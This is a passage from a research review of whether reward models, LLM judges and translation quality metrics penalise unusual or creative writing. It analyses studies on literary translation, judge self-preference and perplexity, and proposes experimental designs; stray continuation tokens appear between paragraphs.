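Every reward model's scores were correlated with this measure. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers. For some individual language models, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, or 4% to 16% of the variation. Some correlations were positive and others negative, so resembling a given model could go with a higher or lower score.

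By design, the measure does not reflect how predictable an answer is in general. A strange answer with averages of −1.5 and −1.7 would have the same Δ*s* of 0.2 as the ordinary one above. The correlations therefore suggest only a preference for the style of certain model families over that of others, and are not evidence of a general typicality bias.

The researchers also did not hold quality fixed. If one family writes better answers, a good reward model will give higher scores to text that resembles that family's. Fein and colleagues suspect that training data is at least partly responsible, because answers from these families are common in public preference datasets and a reward model may learn to reward a familiar style. To test this, researchers would have to rewrite the same answers in each family's style, have people check that they are still equally good, and compare the scores.

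## Literary translations by professionals, scored by machines

The rewording experiments changed texts without trying to improve them. Professional literary translators reword to keep a joke, a rhythm or a character's voice that a word-for-word version would lose, so their work should contain a lot of text that is both unusual and good. But translators also make mistakes, cut phrases and add explanations, and an evaluator should mark these down.

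### Creative departure and infidelity

A creative departure changes the source's wording or imagery but keeps its meaning in context, while an infidelity changes the meaning. *MMTE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how machines translate metaphors, sorts translations in a similar way. An acceptable translation can keep the metaphor, replace it with another (feelings that "color" a judgement in English "cloud" it in Italian), or drop it and keep the sense ("destroyed" for a fire that "devoured" a home). Mistranslations include literal renderings that don't convey the metaphor's meaning.

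So a translation can stay close to the source's words and still be unfaithful. An American "second floor" is one flight of stairs up, which in Dutch is the "eerste verdieping", or first floor. A translator who writes "tweede verdieping" has copied the number and sent the reader up one flight too many. A fair test for a novelty penalty compares creative departures with literal renderings that are equally faithful. (Judges of original fiction have no source text, so this problem doesn't arise for them.)

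### Readers and metrics disagree about novels

Metrics and professional translators disagreed even before LLMs were used for translation. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature*, Thai, Karpinska and colleagues (2022) showed professional translators two translations of paragraphs from French, German and Russian novels, one published and one from Google Translate. The translators preferred the published version 84% of the time, and nearly half of the machine errors they identified were overly literal translations. Yet BLEU and BLONDE, a metric for longer texts, gave Google Translate higher scores on average.

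Both metrics compare a translation with references, which here are other human translations of the same novel. Two translators who each avoid the literal wording may share fewer phrases with each other than either shares with a literal version, so the reference argument could explain the result. It can't explain a similar result from GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4 judge that works without references and did best at telling good translations apart in Agrawal and colleagues' test. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024) reports that GEMBA-MQM rated professional translations above language-model output only 9.6% of the time. It mainly checks for accuracy errors and has trouble distinguishing human translations from literal machine ones.

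*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human translations* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison with readers. It compares published English translations of the openings of 15 recent novels, five each from French, Polish and Japanese, with machine versions. Two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced the machine versions by drafting, reviewing and revising each excerpt.

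Fifteen keen readers each read both versions of two excerpts, about 8,000 words long, without knowing which was which. Every book had two readers, who read the versions in opposite orders. A day later they compared the versions again, side by side, in passages of about 300 words, highlighting good and poor wording and choosing the better passage.

Readers chose the human version in 522 of 772 passage comparisons (68%), a statistically significant preference. They marked 101 words per thousand as poor in the machine versions and 43 in the human ones. When asked which whole excerpt they would rather go on reading, they chose the human version in 19 of 30 cases, a result that could easily be due to chance.

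CometKiwi, MetricX-QE (the quality-estimation version of MetricX) and LiTransProQA scored the same passages without a reference translation. In LiTransProQA, an LLM judge, here Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers a list of questions about a literary translation. All three evaluators gave the machine translations better average scores.

| Evaluator | Better scores are | Human version | Machine version | Kendall's τ with readers |
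|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiTransProQA | higher | 0.920 | 0.996 | −0.124 |
| MetricX-QE, whole passages | lower | 8.657 | 8.347 | −0.075 |
| MetricX-QE, average of paragraphs | lower | 5.671 | 5.184 | −0.216 |
| CometKiwi, average of paragraphs | higher | 0.722 | 0.760 | −0.318 |

None of these evaluators used a reference, so distance from one cannot be the cause. The negative correlations may add little information to the averages, and needn't mean that the evaluators penalised most heavily the passages readers liked most. If τ compares the evaluator's choice in each passage with the readers' choice, −0.318 means that CometKiwi agreed with readers about 34% of the time. An evaluator that chose the machine version every time would agree with 250 of the 772 choices, which gives a τ of −0.35.

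LiTransProQA's preference also comes partly from how the machine translations were made. The agents checked their drafts with a modified version of its questions and sent passages back for revision if the answers were poor. This procedure should produce a machine score close to the observed 0.996. The agents did not use CometKiwi or MetricX-QE, so the preferences of those two metrics are better evidence.

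### What the readers liked

The readers mostly did not praise the human translations for being original. Of the 19 who preferred the human excerpt, 15 mentioned smoothness and 8 said it was easier to follow. In the passage comparisons, the commonest reasons for choosing the human version were smoothness, clear word choice and natural wording. Rich word choice was among the four commonest reasons for choosing the machine version, but not for choosing the human one. (When asked directly which excerpt had the more varied or expressive vocabulary, readers did name the human one more often, by 18 to 10.)

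One reader gives an example from Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*. The machine translation says "his legs refuse obedience", while the human translator wrote that the legs "won't do what they're told to". The human wording is much more ordinary English, though it is further from the Polish idiom if the machine version is as literal as it sounds. It would probably also be more predictable to a language model.

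The result is therefore poor evidence that evaluators penalise improbable text. It fits better with another kind of novelty penalty, on text that differs from the evaluators' training data. Quality estimators learn mostly from ratings of machine translations, which tend to follow the source closely. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* cites a 2025 finding that these metrics prefer literal renderings of idioms. If most of the good translations in an estimator's training data follow the source phrase by phrase, it may score a freer one lower.

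The readers' preference may also be a poor guide to translation quality, because they never saw the original, and a translator can make a passage smoother by leaving out whatever was awkward. In one case from Thai and colleagues, three English experts who did not see the source all preferred the human version of a paragraph because it was clear and flowed well. A professional translator who could see the source preferred Google's version, because the human one had small omissions that changed the meaning and turned a "European-educated chef" into a "trained European chef". CometKiwi and MetricX-QE take the source as input, so they could have given lower scores for similar faults that the readers missed in the 15 novels.

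The two readers of a book also often disagreed. They chose the same excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books, fewer than the 7 or 8 expected by chance. They agreed more often on individual passages, choosing the same version for 64% of them overall and for 80% of those where both thought one version was significantly better. Preferences also varied by book, with readers choosing the machine version in 4% of comparisons for one novel and 88% for another, Asako Yuzuki's *Hooked*. Two readers' disagreement with an evaluator is therefore not enough to show that it is wrong about a particular book, but the preference across all the passages is more reliable.

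The choices also do not simply reflect a prejudice against machines. In 28 of 30 comparisons, readers believed the version they preferred was the human one, but they correctly identified the machine version in only 17. All 11 who preferred the machine excerpt thought a person had translated it. Most of them probably inferred the translator from the quality, although an early wrong guess could also have influenced their reading.

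### Creative shifts, marked one by one

Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026), in *Creativity Bias*, had people annotate individual phrases, because a preference for a whole passage doesn't show which phrases an evaluator disliked. They used extracts of about 150 words from a poem, a short story and a thriller in each of English and Russian. The English texts were translated into Dutch and Catalan, and the Russian ones into Dutch. Each text had three versions in each target language, for a total of 27 translations: one by a professional literary translator, one by GPT-4o prompted to be creative, and one in which a professional corrected the GPT-4o output (post-editing).

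The annotation starts with "units of creative potential", places in the source, such as metaphors and idioms, where a routine translation is inadequate. Doctoral students who were also translators labelled each solution as a reproduction (which keeps the source's idea or image), a creative shift (which departs from it) or an omission. For "Sally had emerged from her book", the Catalan machine version reproduces "had emerged", while the human translator has Sally lift her head. Separately, the professional translators marked errors in each other's work and in the machine output, and could award "Kudos" to especially good solutions.

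The annotations combine into a creativity index:

$$\text{CI}=\left(\frac{\text{creative shifts}}{\text{units of creative potential}}-\frac{\text{error points}-\text{Kudos}}{\text{words in source}}\right)\times 100$$

The human Dutch translation of Amy Lowell's poem "A Bath" had creative shifts in half its units. Three Kudos cancelled its three error points (errors weighted by severity), so its index was 50. GPT-4o's version had fewer creative shifts and 48 error points, so its index was −6.3.

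The index is useful for ranking translations, but it can't isolate a novelty penalty because it combines creativity with accuracy. A metric that measured only errors, and did so perfectly, would still correlate with it. The separate correlations for creativity and errors are more informative. Across nine metrics, correlations with the number of creative shifts ranged from −0.31 to 0.20, and correlations with errors, reversed so that positive values mean agreement, ranged from −0.01 to 0.39.

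These figures are too imprecise to show a penalty. Even if the true correlation were zero, a sample of 27 texts would give a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction about 13% of the time, and testing nine metrics makes it more likely that at least one would reach that level by chance. Most of the metrics also needed a reference translation. Gerrits and colleagues used the human translations as references, so those metrics could score only the 18 machine and post-edited texts.

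CometKiwi, which needs no reference, scored all 27. On the three Catalan texts, it scored every machine version higher than the human one, by 6 to 11 points out of 100. Yet the professionals, who had the source in front of them, gave the human versions 16 error points in total and the machine versions 217. Omissions and additions by the human translators therefore can't justify CometKiwi's scores, and this is the best answer in this data to the objection about infidelity. Across all nine source-and-language combinations, though, CometKiwi scored the human version higher in four and the machine version higher in five. Outside Catalan, its scores look more like a failure to distinguish the versions than a consistent penalty on the human ones.

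### An LLM judge marks good solutions as errors

Gerrits and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to mark errors in each translation, telling it to be precise and ignore matters of preference. Of the 38 solutions that had earned Kudos, it marked 15 as errors, 7 of them as major. One was a Dutch rendering of "inwardly assenting" that means roughly "had to agree tacitly".

The judge also marked "eerste verdieping", the correct Dutch translation of the American "second floor", as an error, but accepted the machine's literal and incorrect "tweede verdieping". In a less clear case, the Catalan translators converted "thirteen feet and two inches" to four metres and ten centimetres. Converting the units is good practice, but the correct figure is 4.01 metres, so the judge had some reason to object.

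The judge marked 15 of the 38 Kudos (39%), but this rate needs a baseline because the judge also marked much that the professionals considered correct. Of its 325 marks, 233 matched no professional annotation, which is about one for every 18 words of source text. If each of these covered two words and they fell at random, about 24% of four-word phrases and 32% of six-word phrases would contain part of one. The observed 39% is higher, but perhaps not by much. The results also varied by language pair. The judge marked 9 of 15 Kudos from English to Dutch, 5 of 10 from English to Catalan, and only one from Russian to Dutch.

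Gerrits and colleagues conclude that the judge favours machine translations, because it marked more errors than the professionals did in human translations and fewer in machine ones. The totals of their counts for the individual texts suggest a simpler description.

| | Human | Post-edited | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found by professionals | 49 | 80 | 157 |
| Errors found by the judge | 104 | 110 | 109 |
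| Errors found by both | 14 | 29 | 48 |
| Creative shifts found by annotators | 103 | 66 | 35 |
| Creative shifts found by the judge | 55 | 56 | 54 |

The judge found almost the same number of errors and creative shifts in every kind of translation. A judge that marks about twelve errors per text regardless of quality will seem too harsh on the best texts and too lenient on the worst. This is insensitivity to quality rather than a penalty for creativity, although it hurts good creative translations just as a penalty would.

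The comparison between genres is better evidence of a penalty. The professionals found fewer errors in the poems (84) than in the thrillers (107), while the judge found more in the poems (137) than in the thrillers (93). A constant rate of marking can't produce this reversal. The poems also contained more creative shifts.

Even here, the method may account for some of the apparent penalty on creativity. The judge assessed one sentence at a time, with the neighbouring sentences as context, because it had found very few errors when given whole texts. Gerrits and colleagues noticed that it then reported omissions and additions when a translator had only moved a phrase into the next sentence. New instructions reduced these false alarms but did not eliminate them. Free translations, and perhaps poems especially, move phrases between sentences more than literal ones do, so the false alarms may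 have lowered their scores more.

### Translations that read like English novels

Samples can be much larger if programs replace the annotators. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) analysed 130,486 paragraphs from translations of 106 novels in 16 languages. Their version of Thai and colleagues' collection included human translations, Google Translate output and translations by TranslateGemma, an open translation model from Google.

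They measured fluency as resemblance to fiction originally written in English. To exclude subject matter, they replaced every word with its part of speech, so "Ivan asked" becomes a proper noun followed by a past-tense verb. They then trained a classifier to distinguish translated paragraphs from paragraphs in 115 English novels published between 1800 and 1930. A paragraph's fluency score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it was originally written in English. They used CometKiwi scores to estimate faithfulness.

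Longer paragraphs scored lower on both measures, so Griebel and Underwood controlled for length. The remaining rank correlation between fluency and CometKiwi was −0.083 overall, −0.078 for human translations, −0.051 for Google Translate and +0.013 for TranslateGemma. All four are statistically significant because there are so many paragraphs, but even the strongest accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks.

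Griebel and Underwood raise two possibilities. Translators may give up some accuracy when they make a text read like native English, as theorists have argued since Friedrich Schleiermacher in 1813, or CometKiwi may give higher scores to translationese, as BLEU does with ordinary references. Their study can't distinguish between the two because CometKiwi is its only measure of faithfulness.

They also translated TranslateGemma's output back into the source language, compared the result with the original, and checked CometKiwi against this second measure. The two agreed well. But a literal translation is easier to turn back into the original than a free one, so this check may favour literal wording for the same reason CometKiwi does.

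A paragraph can score low on the fluency measure because it sounds translated or because it sounds modern. Human translators of old novels may imitate the prose of the period, while a current language model normally writes contemporary English. High fluency here means grammar typical of a Victorian novel, which is unusual for a metric trained mostly on news and social media.

### What matching on accuracy would settle

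These studies would be stronger if bilingual experts checked each passage for changes of meaning and the scores were compared only for pairs in which both versions were equally accurate. For the 15 novels, this would rule out the possibility that CometKiwi and MetricX-QE were marking down omissions and additions. If the metrics still scored the machine versions higher, that would be evidence of bias.

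Matching passages for accuracy would not show that the bias is against unusual writing. Equally accurate passages can still differ in smoothness, and the human versions that readers liked may be the more predictable English. Researchers would also have to measure how improbable each passage is under a language model and check whether scores fall as improbability rises. Matching also wouldn't settle the readers' disagreements about whole books, which would require more than two readers per book. Nor would it show whether training on machine output causes the bias. Testing that would require a second estimator that is also trained on ratings of professional literary translations.

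Gerrits and colleagues come closest to a matched design because they recorded errors separately from creative shifts, but they don't report the matched comparison. Their annotators labelled 204 units as creative shifts and 352 as reproductions. Excluding every unit in which professionals marked an error would leave faithful departures and faithful literal renderings from the same texts, and one could then compare how often GPT-5.2 marked each kind as wrong. This would need no new annotation. If, for example, 150 shifts and 250 reproductions remained, and GPT-5.2 marked 35% of the shifts and 20% of the reproductions as wrong, the gap would be more than three times its standard error. That calculation treats the units as independent, which overstates the precision because the phrases come from only six source texts.

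## Whether LLM judges prefer predictable writing

GPT-5.2 marked many of the best solutions in the literary translations as errors, but its marks don't show whether improbable wording was the reason. Several studies have tested whether LLM judges prefer probable text. The judges could have learned such a preference from the typicality bias in human preference data. The studies' headline results conflict, but much of the conflict arises because they compared the judges with different things.

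### Why a correlation proves little

The simplest test is to correlate a judge's scores with the perplexity of the texts. A negative correlation can mean that the judge prefers predictable writing, but an unbiased judge can produce one too, because incoherent text also has high perplexity and deserves low scores.

Suppose a judge scores quality perfectly on a set of stories, a fifth of which are incoherent. The coherent stories average 70 points and 2.0 nats of surprise per token (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms), while the incoherent ones average 30 points and 2.8 nats. Within each group, the standard deviations are 10 points and 0.4 nats, and surprise is uncorrelated with quality and therefore with score. Over all the stories, however, the correlation between surprise and score is −0.53.

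Human ratings show a weak correlation of the same kind. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people rated 200 short stories on 11 qualities. Stories with higher perplexity got slightly lower ratings on almost every quality, and the strongest correlation (−0.23) was for effectiveness.

Factual questions make a preference for predictable writing harder to isolate, because a judge that knows the answer will also find it probable. A model that knows the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a high probability and also correctly picks it. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions, often with the two answers in different languages. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, preference and the difference in log perplexity had a correlation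 of about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. This correlation may partly reflect knowledge of the answers. The language of the answer explained further variation, especially for Yoruba.

### Judges compared with human voters

The claim that judges overrate predictable text goes back to *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first posted in 2024. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. For each pair of answers, they calculated the difference in perplexity under the judge, then grouped the pairs by this difference and compared how often the judge and the voters chose the first answer in each group.

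Perplexity influenced four of the six judges more than it influenced the voters. The same was true of later Llama models. For those four judges, it made little difference whether one of the answers was the judge's own. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs, is a preference for predictable text, since a model's own outputs are more predictable to it than those of other models.

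The only control for quality here is one user's vote, which is noisy. Suppose the more predictable answer is better in 80% of pairs. Voters who identify the better answer 75% of the time will choose the predictable one in 65% of pairs. A judge that identifies the better answer 90% of the time, and has no bias towards predictable text, will choose it in 74%. The judge will appear to overrate predictable text by 9 points, although it is only more accurate than the voters. This explanation is plausible for the later Llama models, but less so for Vicuna-7b and Koala-13b, small models from 2023 that were probably less reliable than the voters.

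Noise also affects the paper's measure of self-preference. GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own answers (94%), but with only 118 of the 278 votes against them (42%). The difference, 0.52, was the largest of any judge. But GPT-4's answers won 88% of these votes, and when one side is usually better, many of the votes against it are mistakes. If GPT-4's answer was really better in 95% of pairs and each vote had an 8% chance of being wrong, a judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 and 38% of those against, a "bias" of 0.62. By the same arithmetic, a model whose answers usually lose would get a negative score, and three of the eight judges had one.

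The researchers also couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they never tested their explanation on the judge with the highest self-preference score.

### Self-preference among equally predictable outputs

If predictability explains self-preference, a judge should not favour its own outputs over other models' outputs that it finds equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) checked this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that answer yes-or-no questions about single requirements. In LiveCodeBench, the judge decides whether a program passes a particular test, and in IFEval, whether an answer follows an instruction such as "no commas". A computer can check both. HealthBench's requirements for medical advice are more subjective, so for these the researchers treated the majority vote of five models as correct.

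Their measure uses only requirements that an output fails. It divides the share of these that a judge wrongly marks as met in its own outputs by the average share for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For example, the small model Qwen 3 4B wrongly judged that its own programs passed 29% of the tests they failed, compared with 13% for unrelated models' programs, a ratio of 2.2.

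The researchers then sorted all outputs by their perplexity under each of nine open judges and recalculated the ratio for the most predictable quarter. The middle column below is an unweighted average of the nine judges' ratios, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Benchmark | All outputs | Most predictable quarter (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) |
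| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) |
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) |

When outputs are grouped into quarters by predictability, self-preference clearly remains for code. On HealthBench, these judges showed almost no self-preference to begin with, and on IFEval it is absent from the most predictable quarter. The other quarters provide little evidence because a judge's own outputs rarely fall in them. Each quarter is also broad, so a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones in it.

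So predictability does not fully explain self-preference, at least for code. Shared mistakes could also contribute, since a model that misreads a programming task may write a bug and then miss it for the same reason. Recognition may matter too, as the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for the judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. But Pombal and colleagues did not test whether judges favour predictable outputs in general. A judge could favour both its own outputs and predictable ones, and judging whether a program passes a test leaves little room for taste.

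### Stories by people and stories by models

Tutone and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge prefers AI writing to human writing, using 100 stories posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, one quality per request, with no information about who wrote it. It gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11, while human raters did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration.

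Counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement. The human raters' averages also favoured the AI stories on 10 of the 11 qualities, but their ratings varied more. The table shows the average score of the AI stories minus that of the human-written ones.

| Quality | Human raters | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Originality | +0.05 | +0.32 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 |
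| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 |
| Overall creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 |

On overall creativity, the judge favoured the AI stories about as much as the human raters did, but it gave every AI story the top mark, so it could not have favoured them much more. On novelty, it favoured the AI stories far more than the raters did.

It is less clear that predictability was the reason. For the human stories, both the judge's scores and the human ratings fell as perplexity rose, perhaps because some of the amateur writing was clumsy. For the AI stories, the judge's scores rose very slightly with perplexity, but they varied so little that this means almost nothing. The human ratings are also a weak standard. Each story received about 2.2 ratings on average, mostly from native Italian speakers, who could choose to read the human stories in a machine translation that may have smoothed their style.

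None of the automatic measures Tutone and colleagues tried was a good substitute for human ratings. The Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text's wording already appears on the web, correlated at only 0.07 with human ratings of creativity.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) studied how authorship labels affect judgement. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them, and people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the named style. For "Science Fiction", Queneau invents alien words such as "vrxtz", while GPT-4 mostly turns the bus into a shuttle and the overcoat into a space jacket. Models that saw no author labels chose GPT-4's version in 30 of 38 responses, while people chose it in 15 of 30. One model's response criticised Queneau's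 version because it "feels more like a parody or pastiche of sci-fi tropes".

This apparent penalty for originality comes from one exercise out of 30, and the 38 responses to it came from only 13 models, which each answered up to three times. Across all 30 exercises, the models chose GPT-4's text 49.4% of the time without labels, and people chose it 55.3% of the time. In a second experiment with 14 models as both writers and judges, the judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time. Haverals and Martin didn't measure perplexity. The English translation of Queneau has been in print for decades, so the models may have seen it in training and been able to predict even its strangest wording easily.

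The labels had a much larger effect than the texts. The models chose the AI version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were reversed. People chose it 47.8% and 61.5% of the time, respectively.

A judge can also favour human writing. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score 300 story plots with a detailed rubric. Human plots averaged 2.69 out of 5 and AI plots 2.02. The researchers consider the judge barely better than chance at identifying the human plots, but this is partly because they required a score of at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all of them human.

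The AI plots in that study were no more predictable than the human ones. Their average perplexity was 7.4, compared with 7.0 for the human plots, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely. Comparing human with AI texts can therefore show whether a judge prefers AI writing, but not whether it prefers predictable writing.

### Following judges through training

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* compares LLM judges with earlier versions of themselves instead of with people. It tests whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing.

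The study follows two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each starts with a base model, which developers then train on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and on preference pairs (DPO). OLMo-2 has a further stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers had the model from each stage write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and measured the stories' surprise under the other family's base model. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those from their base model, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. Nearly all of the drop came at the SFT stage.

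Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed the judge two stories, followed by an unfinished sentence that said which response was better, and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders of the stories. For each judge they then fitted the regression

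$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x-s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x-\log \ell_y)$$

where *pₓ* is the probability of choosing story *x* over story *y*, *s* is a story's surprise in nats per token and ℓ is its length. The last term separates a preference for long or short stories from the effect of surprise. If *b* is negative, the judge leans towards the more predictable story. With *b* = −0.057, for example, a story that is 0.40 nats less surprising than its rival gains 2.3 percentage points.

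A judge that can't do the task still produces probabilities, and the regression will still give a slope. The researchers therefore first checked whether each judge could tell a story from a damaged copy. The main check used 60 pairs, each with an intact story and the same words in random order, and a judge passed if it preferred the intact story in at least 80% of them. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the intact story under two wordings of the question.

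| Judge | *b*, asked which is better | 95% interval | Prefers intact story: "better" | Prefers intact story: "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | −0.12 to −0.01 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | −0.11 to 0.01 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | −0.16 to 0.03 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | −0.18 to 0.03 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 0.024 | −0.01 to 0.06 | 97% | 88% |
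| Zephyr SFT | 0.023 | −0.02 to 0.08 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 0.076 | −0.03 to 0.20 | 98% | 40% |

When asked which story was better, every judge passed the test, and training hardly changed the slopes. OLMo-2's slope changed by −0.012 from the base model to the final one, or about half a percentage point on an average pair. No trained judge's estimated preference for the predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point.

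With only ten prompts, the true change could be somewhat larger. The researchers resampled the prompts 5,000 times, each time refitting the base judge and the trained judge on the same sample. The upper 95% limit on the change was 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in surprise. A 2.7-point shift in probability would reverse about 4% of a judge's choices if its probabilities were spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points.

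Length mattered more. If the regression's logarithm is natural, a story twice as long as its rival gained about 12 points with the fully trained Zephyr judge and lost about 11 with the OLMo-2 judge.

### How far the training result reaches

The study measures how a judge changes in training, so it can miss a preference that was there from the start. OLMo-2's base model already leaned towards predictable stories, and its interval is the only one in the table that excludes zero. The result is therefore compatible with that of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished judges with people. OLMo-2's lean is also smaller than the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues estimated in human helpfulness ratings, which works out at about 14 points per nat for an evenly matched pair, compared with 6 or 7 here. (The texts and methods differ too much for more than a rough comparison.)

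Two families of small models may also say little about current judges, which are far larger and go through much more training.

The most serious problem is that every pair compared stories from two different training stages. The more predictable story usually came from the more thoroughly trained model, so it may also have been the better story. If training made a judge better at recognising good stories but reduced its preference for predictable ones, the two changes would push *b* in opposite directions and could cancel out.

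The researchers tried to separate the two by adding the difference in training stage to the regression. On the longer stories, OLMo-2's slopes were then −0.032 for the base model and 0.011 for the final one. Because adding one closely related variable can change the sign, the researchers make no claim about whether these judges like or dislike predictable writing, only that they did not detect the growth they were looking for.

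### Asking which story is more creative

When asked which story was more creative, all five trained judges failed the check with scrambled stories, although both base models passed. The three OLMo-2 judges mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT judge confidently chose the scrambled story 87% of the time.

The researchers suggest that this judge treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", regardless of the text's quality. This is the opposite of a novelty penalty, but it would be just as harmful in a judge of creative writing.

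They ruled out two other explanations. Putting the question in each model's usual chat format made little difference for the two SFT judges. The prompt for "better" also contained the phrase "The more better response", because the program had replaced only the word "creative". With the grammar corrected, the two SFT judges still preferred the intact story 95% and 97% of the time.

Lu and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to wording. They asked judges whether a solution to a practical problem was "conventional" in one version of the prompt and "unconventional" in another. About 20% of the evaluations contradicted each other across the two versions. Before asking a judge about creativity or novelty, researchers should therefore check that it can tell a story from nonsense under the same wording.

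### A design that would settle the matter

None of these studies both varied predictability and held quality fixed.

| Study | Measure of predictability | Control for quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | perplexity under the judge | one user's vote per pair | four of six judges leaned further towards predictable text than voters |
| Pombal and colleagues | perplexity under the judge | automatic checks, or a vote of five models | self-preference survived for code |
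| Tutone and colleagues | perplexity under Llama models | about two ratings per story | judge favoured AI stories |
| Haverals and Martin | none | people's choices on the same pairs | no overall lean towards AI text in the main test |
| Lu and colleagues | perplexity | all human plots counted as creative | judge favoured human plots |
| *Is the Judge Its Twin?* | surprise under the base models | the judge's own verdict on quality, in some fits | training added little or no lean |

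The missing experiment would use pairs of stories for the same prompt, similar in length and equal in quality, that differ only in how predictable they are. The researchers behind *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tried to build such pairs with the fully trained Zephyr model. First they asked it for stories that it would give a probability below 10%. The results were no more surprising to another model than ordinary stories. (Verbalized sampling makes a similar request, but its success lies in making answers differ from one another, which doesn't require any of them to be improbable.)

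Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did make the stories less predictable, adding 0.77 nats per token, but it also made them less coherent. The two researchers rated four sampled pairs without knowing which story was which. They gave every story sampled at 1.0 a coherence score of 5 out of 5, and gave those sampled at 1.3 scores of 2, 3, 4 and 4. One of the stories sampled at 1.3 contradicts itself by saying that a river that hasn't existed for centuries is both on a map and missing from it.

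Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in surprise, though by only 0.18 nats on average. They read the pair with the largest gap from each of four prompts, and the less predictable stories scored 4.5, 4, 2 and 1. They had required every less predictable story to score at least 3, so they stopped without showing any of the pairs to a judge. A judge that preferred the predictable stories might have been right, since the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they read.

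The two high scores show that good, less predictable stories exist, and a stronger model or human writers could supply more of them. It is harder to ensure that the two stories in a pair are equally good, because noisy ratings can make unequal stories look equal. Suppose the predictable stories in a collection have an average quality of 65 and the unusual ones 55, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and each rating has a random error with the same standard deviation. If a predictable story and an unusual one both get a single rating of 60, the best estimates of their true quality are 62.5 and 57.5, because each estimate shrinks towards its group's average. An unbiased judge would then tend to choose the predictable story and appear biased. If both stories instead averaged 60 over nine ratings, the gap between the estimates would be 1 point rather than 5.

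The raters could share the judge's preferences, so they should mark specific faults, such as contradictions and missing steps in the plot, as well as giving an overall score. The researchers should measure surprise with a model unrelated to the judge, and again with the judge itself, to see which matters. They should also have a separate group of people choose between the stories in each pair. If people split evenly and the judge mostly chooses the predictable story, the judge has a typicality bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting a judge that chooses the predictable story 55% of the time, the researchers would need about 780 independent pairs, almost four times as many as each judge saw in the training study.

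## Choosing and training translations by metric score

If an evaluator does give predictable writing higher scores, this matters most when developers use those scores to decide what people read. Translation researchers were using metrics this way well before reward models became common. They pick the highest-scoring of several translations, or train a system to produce higher-scoring ones. Both methods select for high scores, and a translation can score high because it is good or because the metric overrates it.

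### Reranking and MBR decoding

In reranking by quality estimation, the developer samples many translations of the same sentence, scores each one against the source with a metric such as CometKiwi, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding works with metrics that need a reference, and uses the candidates as references for one another. The system samples candidates *y₁* to *y_N*. The metric *u* then scores each candidate with each of the others as its reference, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest average:

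$$\hat y=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{y_i}\;\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}u(y_i,y_j)$$

The system scores each candidate translation against all the candidates. With 1,000 candidates, that takes about a million scores per sentence. Nobody knows which reference a human translator would write, so the system treats the candidates as plausible references and picks the one that scores best on average against them. A wording that the system samples several times counts several times in that average.

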